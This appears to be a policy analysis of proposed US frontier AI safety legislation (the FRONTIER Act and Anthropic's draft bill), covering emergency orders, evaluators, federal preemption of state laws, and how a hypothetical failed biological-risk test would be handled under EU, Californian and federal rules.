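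If these rules had applied in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, officials would have had to tell Congress their reasons within three days. The bill also bars all federal officials, including the president, from restricting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through its emergency orders. A president who wanted to avoid this procedure might still claim some other ground, such as trade.

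Another weakness of the bill is that the under secretary can raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, Congress will have to pass another law to cover those models.

### Anthropic's draft and its critics

Anthropic's draft uses almost the same definition of a catastrophe but makes a model harder to block. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model.

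*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of not issuing an order.

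Critics also object to the draft's evaluators, who would have to register with the Commerce Department but wouldn't need a licence. The department could never set standards for them, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Both bills let developers pay their evaluators, so the important difference is whether anyone can disqualify an evaluator for being too lenient.

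Anthropic has reason to fear an administration that can withdraw its products overnight without explanation. A judge would be less likely than a cabinet secretary to act on a political grudge, and courts can issue temporary orders within days. But the judge would have to weigh competing technical evidence about a new kind of model from the developer's experts and a badly funded government centre. The FRONTIER Act also lets a judge review the government's decision, but only after the model is off the market, which is the safer order if the danger is real.

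The draft also fits poorly with Dario Amodei's call for a federal agency that could block unsafe models, because it gives that decision to a court. But Hashim says the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its rules on company security and its handling of models that escape containment or automate AI research.

Anthropic promised changes within days of the leak. It called its wording on state laws "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Hashim reports that Anthropic also suggested it would address some of the other complaints in later proposals. The company has not firmly answered the two main criticisms, on licensing and on blocking models.

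### One failed test under three sets of rules

Suppose that on 1 March a developer finds that its new model can help a beginner make a biological weapon, a greater risk than the developer's own framework allows. The developer plans to release the model on 1 April, and its researchers are already using it.

Under the EU's rules, the Commission would already know that the model existed, because a developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold. It wouldn't automatically know about the failed test, because nobody has been hurt, so there is no incident to report, and the test results aren't due until the company releases the model. The AI Office would probably find out around 1 April. It could ask for information sooner, test the model itself, demand safeguards, and have the model restricted or withdrawn in Europe. The company could respond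 by releasing the model everywhere else.

California might learn of the danger from the next quarterly summary, which could arrive after the release. The public would see a summary of the company's risk assessment on the day of the release. No state official could stop the release under SB 53, but the attorney general could sue afterwards for up to $1 million per violation if the company had broken its own framework. An earlier warning would most likely come from an employee on the safety team who was willing to call the attorney general.

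Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier would probably be the first outsider to learn of the test, because it has continuing access to the company's records. But the verifier has to ask for those records, and the bill doesn't require the company to tell it about a bad result. If the verifier found the result on 5 March and decided on 7 March that the danger was imminent, the Commerce Secretary would know by 10 March and could immediately suspend the model's release and internal use.

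This is the only one of the three systems in which someone outside the company with the power to block the release would probably hear about the test beforehand. It would work only if the verifier asked the right question and the Secretary chose to act, because the bill allows but does not require an emergency order. The company could also argue that a model behind good safeguards poses no "imminent" risk.

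### Whether federal law should override the states

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the areas of outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risks. States could still regulate how people use AI and protect children from it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names existing laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets, even though the bill refers to "new" obligations.

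Obernolte and Trahan argue in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the risks of AI cross state lines. The industry's argument is mostly about cost. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and passed 131. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much faster adoption would be.

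Matt Schruers, who leads the association, worries most about smaller businesses. At a debate on 1 December, he gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Conflicts of that kind are a good reason for national rules, but frontier safety laws create few of them. Kwon and Casper call California's and New York's provisions on internal use nearly identical. Where the two states differ, as on deadlines, a company can obey both by following the stricter rule. Duties that begin at $500 million in revenue also don't affect start-ups.

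Some Republicans also oppose overriding state law. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, agrees that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks but wants states to keep experimenting with other rules. He objected to a provision in the sponsors' June draft that would have blocked for three years any state laws on how companies develop models, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI". The FRONTIER Act's override covers fewer subjects but has no end date.

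The override has no starting date, so it would apparently take effect when the president signed the bill. Large developers would have a year to publish a federal framework and hire an auditor, and the verifiers could start work even later. In the meantime, the states could no longer enforce their own requirements on these subjects.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrides state laws so broadly. He wrote before the narrower bill, but his view explains why some people who want federal oversight would prefer no federal law to this one.

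Trahan has since moved towards them. On 19 November she published an outline under which federal law would be a floor, so states could keep laws that protect people better, but somebody would have to decide which laws do. California's law is weaker than the bill on reporting, because it gives companies 15 days to report most incidents instead of 72 hours, but stronger on whistleblowers, whom the bill as introduced doesn't protect. A court could keep the whole Californian law, strike it all down or rule on each clause separately, and companies might wait years for the decision.

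### Pressure without a statute

Trump's administration has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year freeze on such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money.

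The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the Federal Trade Commission has the authority to cancel a state law. It may well be right, but the administration doesn't always need a court ruling to get a state law changed. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law before any judge had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

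Fiefia's bill in Utah would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and it would have let whistleblowers sue. It passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter was enough to stop the bill, which died in the Senate. Fiefia later beat a sitting senator in his party's primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

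### What could become law

Obernolte told a conference in September that he hoped the FRONTIER Act would get a hearing in November and a full House vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that hasn't passed when the present Congress ends in early January has to start again.

Trahan will be in a stronger position in the new Democratic Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to her changes. Besides the floor for state laws, her new version would require more incident reports and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

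A floor would please the states but lose Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so the 56 Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. Trump could then veto the bill. He has asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and a floor that lets every state add its own rules would not meet that request. On the latest count, the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override him.

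The Democrats have something to bargain with. If the Electronic Privacy Information Center is right about the law, only Congress can give the companies the single national rulebook they want, so the companies, and perhaps Trump, have a reason to accept audits and emergency orders in exchange. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, told Saxena's conference that large developers and safety advocates already agree on disclosure and outside audits. But the Democrats have less to offer the more state laws they insist on keeping. They could also attach AI rules to a bill that Trump would find hard to veto. Legislators from both parties are already trying to attach restrictions on chip sales to the annual defence bill.

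Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further and ban superintelligence. A ban would set a clearer standard than a comparison of benefits and risks, if officials could define superintelligence. Trump, who wants America to build it first, would almost certainly veto a ban.

If Congress passes nothing, the state laws will stay in force and more will probably follow. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. Frontier developers would then be regulated by state rules that mostly let each company choose its own standard, with fines that the largest companies can earn back in minutes. The EU could impose much larger penalties, but it can take a model off the market only in Europe.
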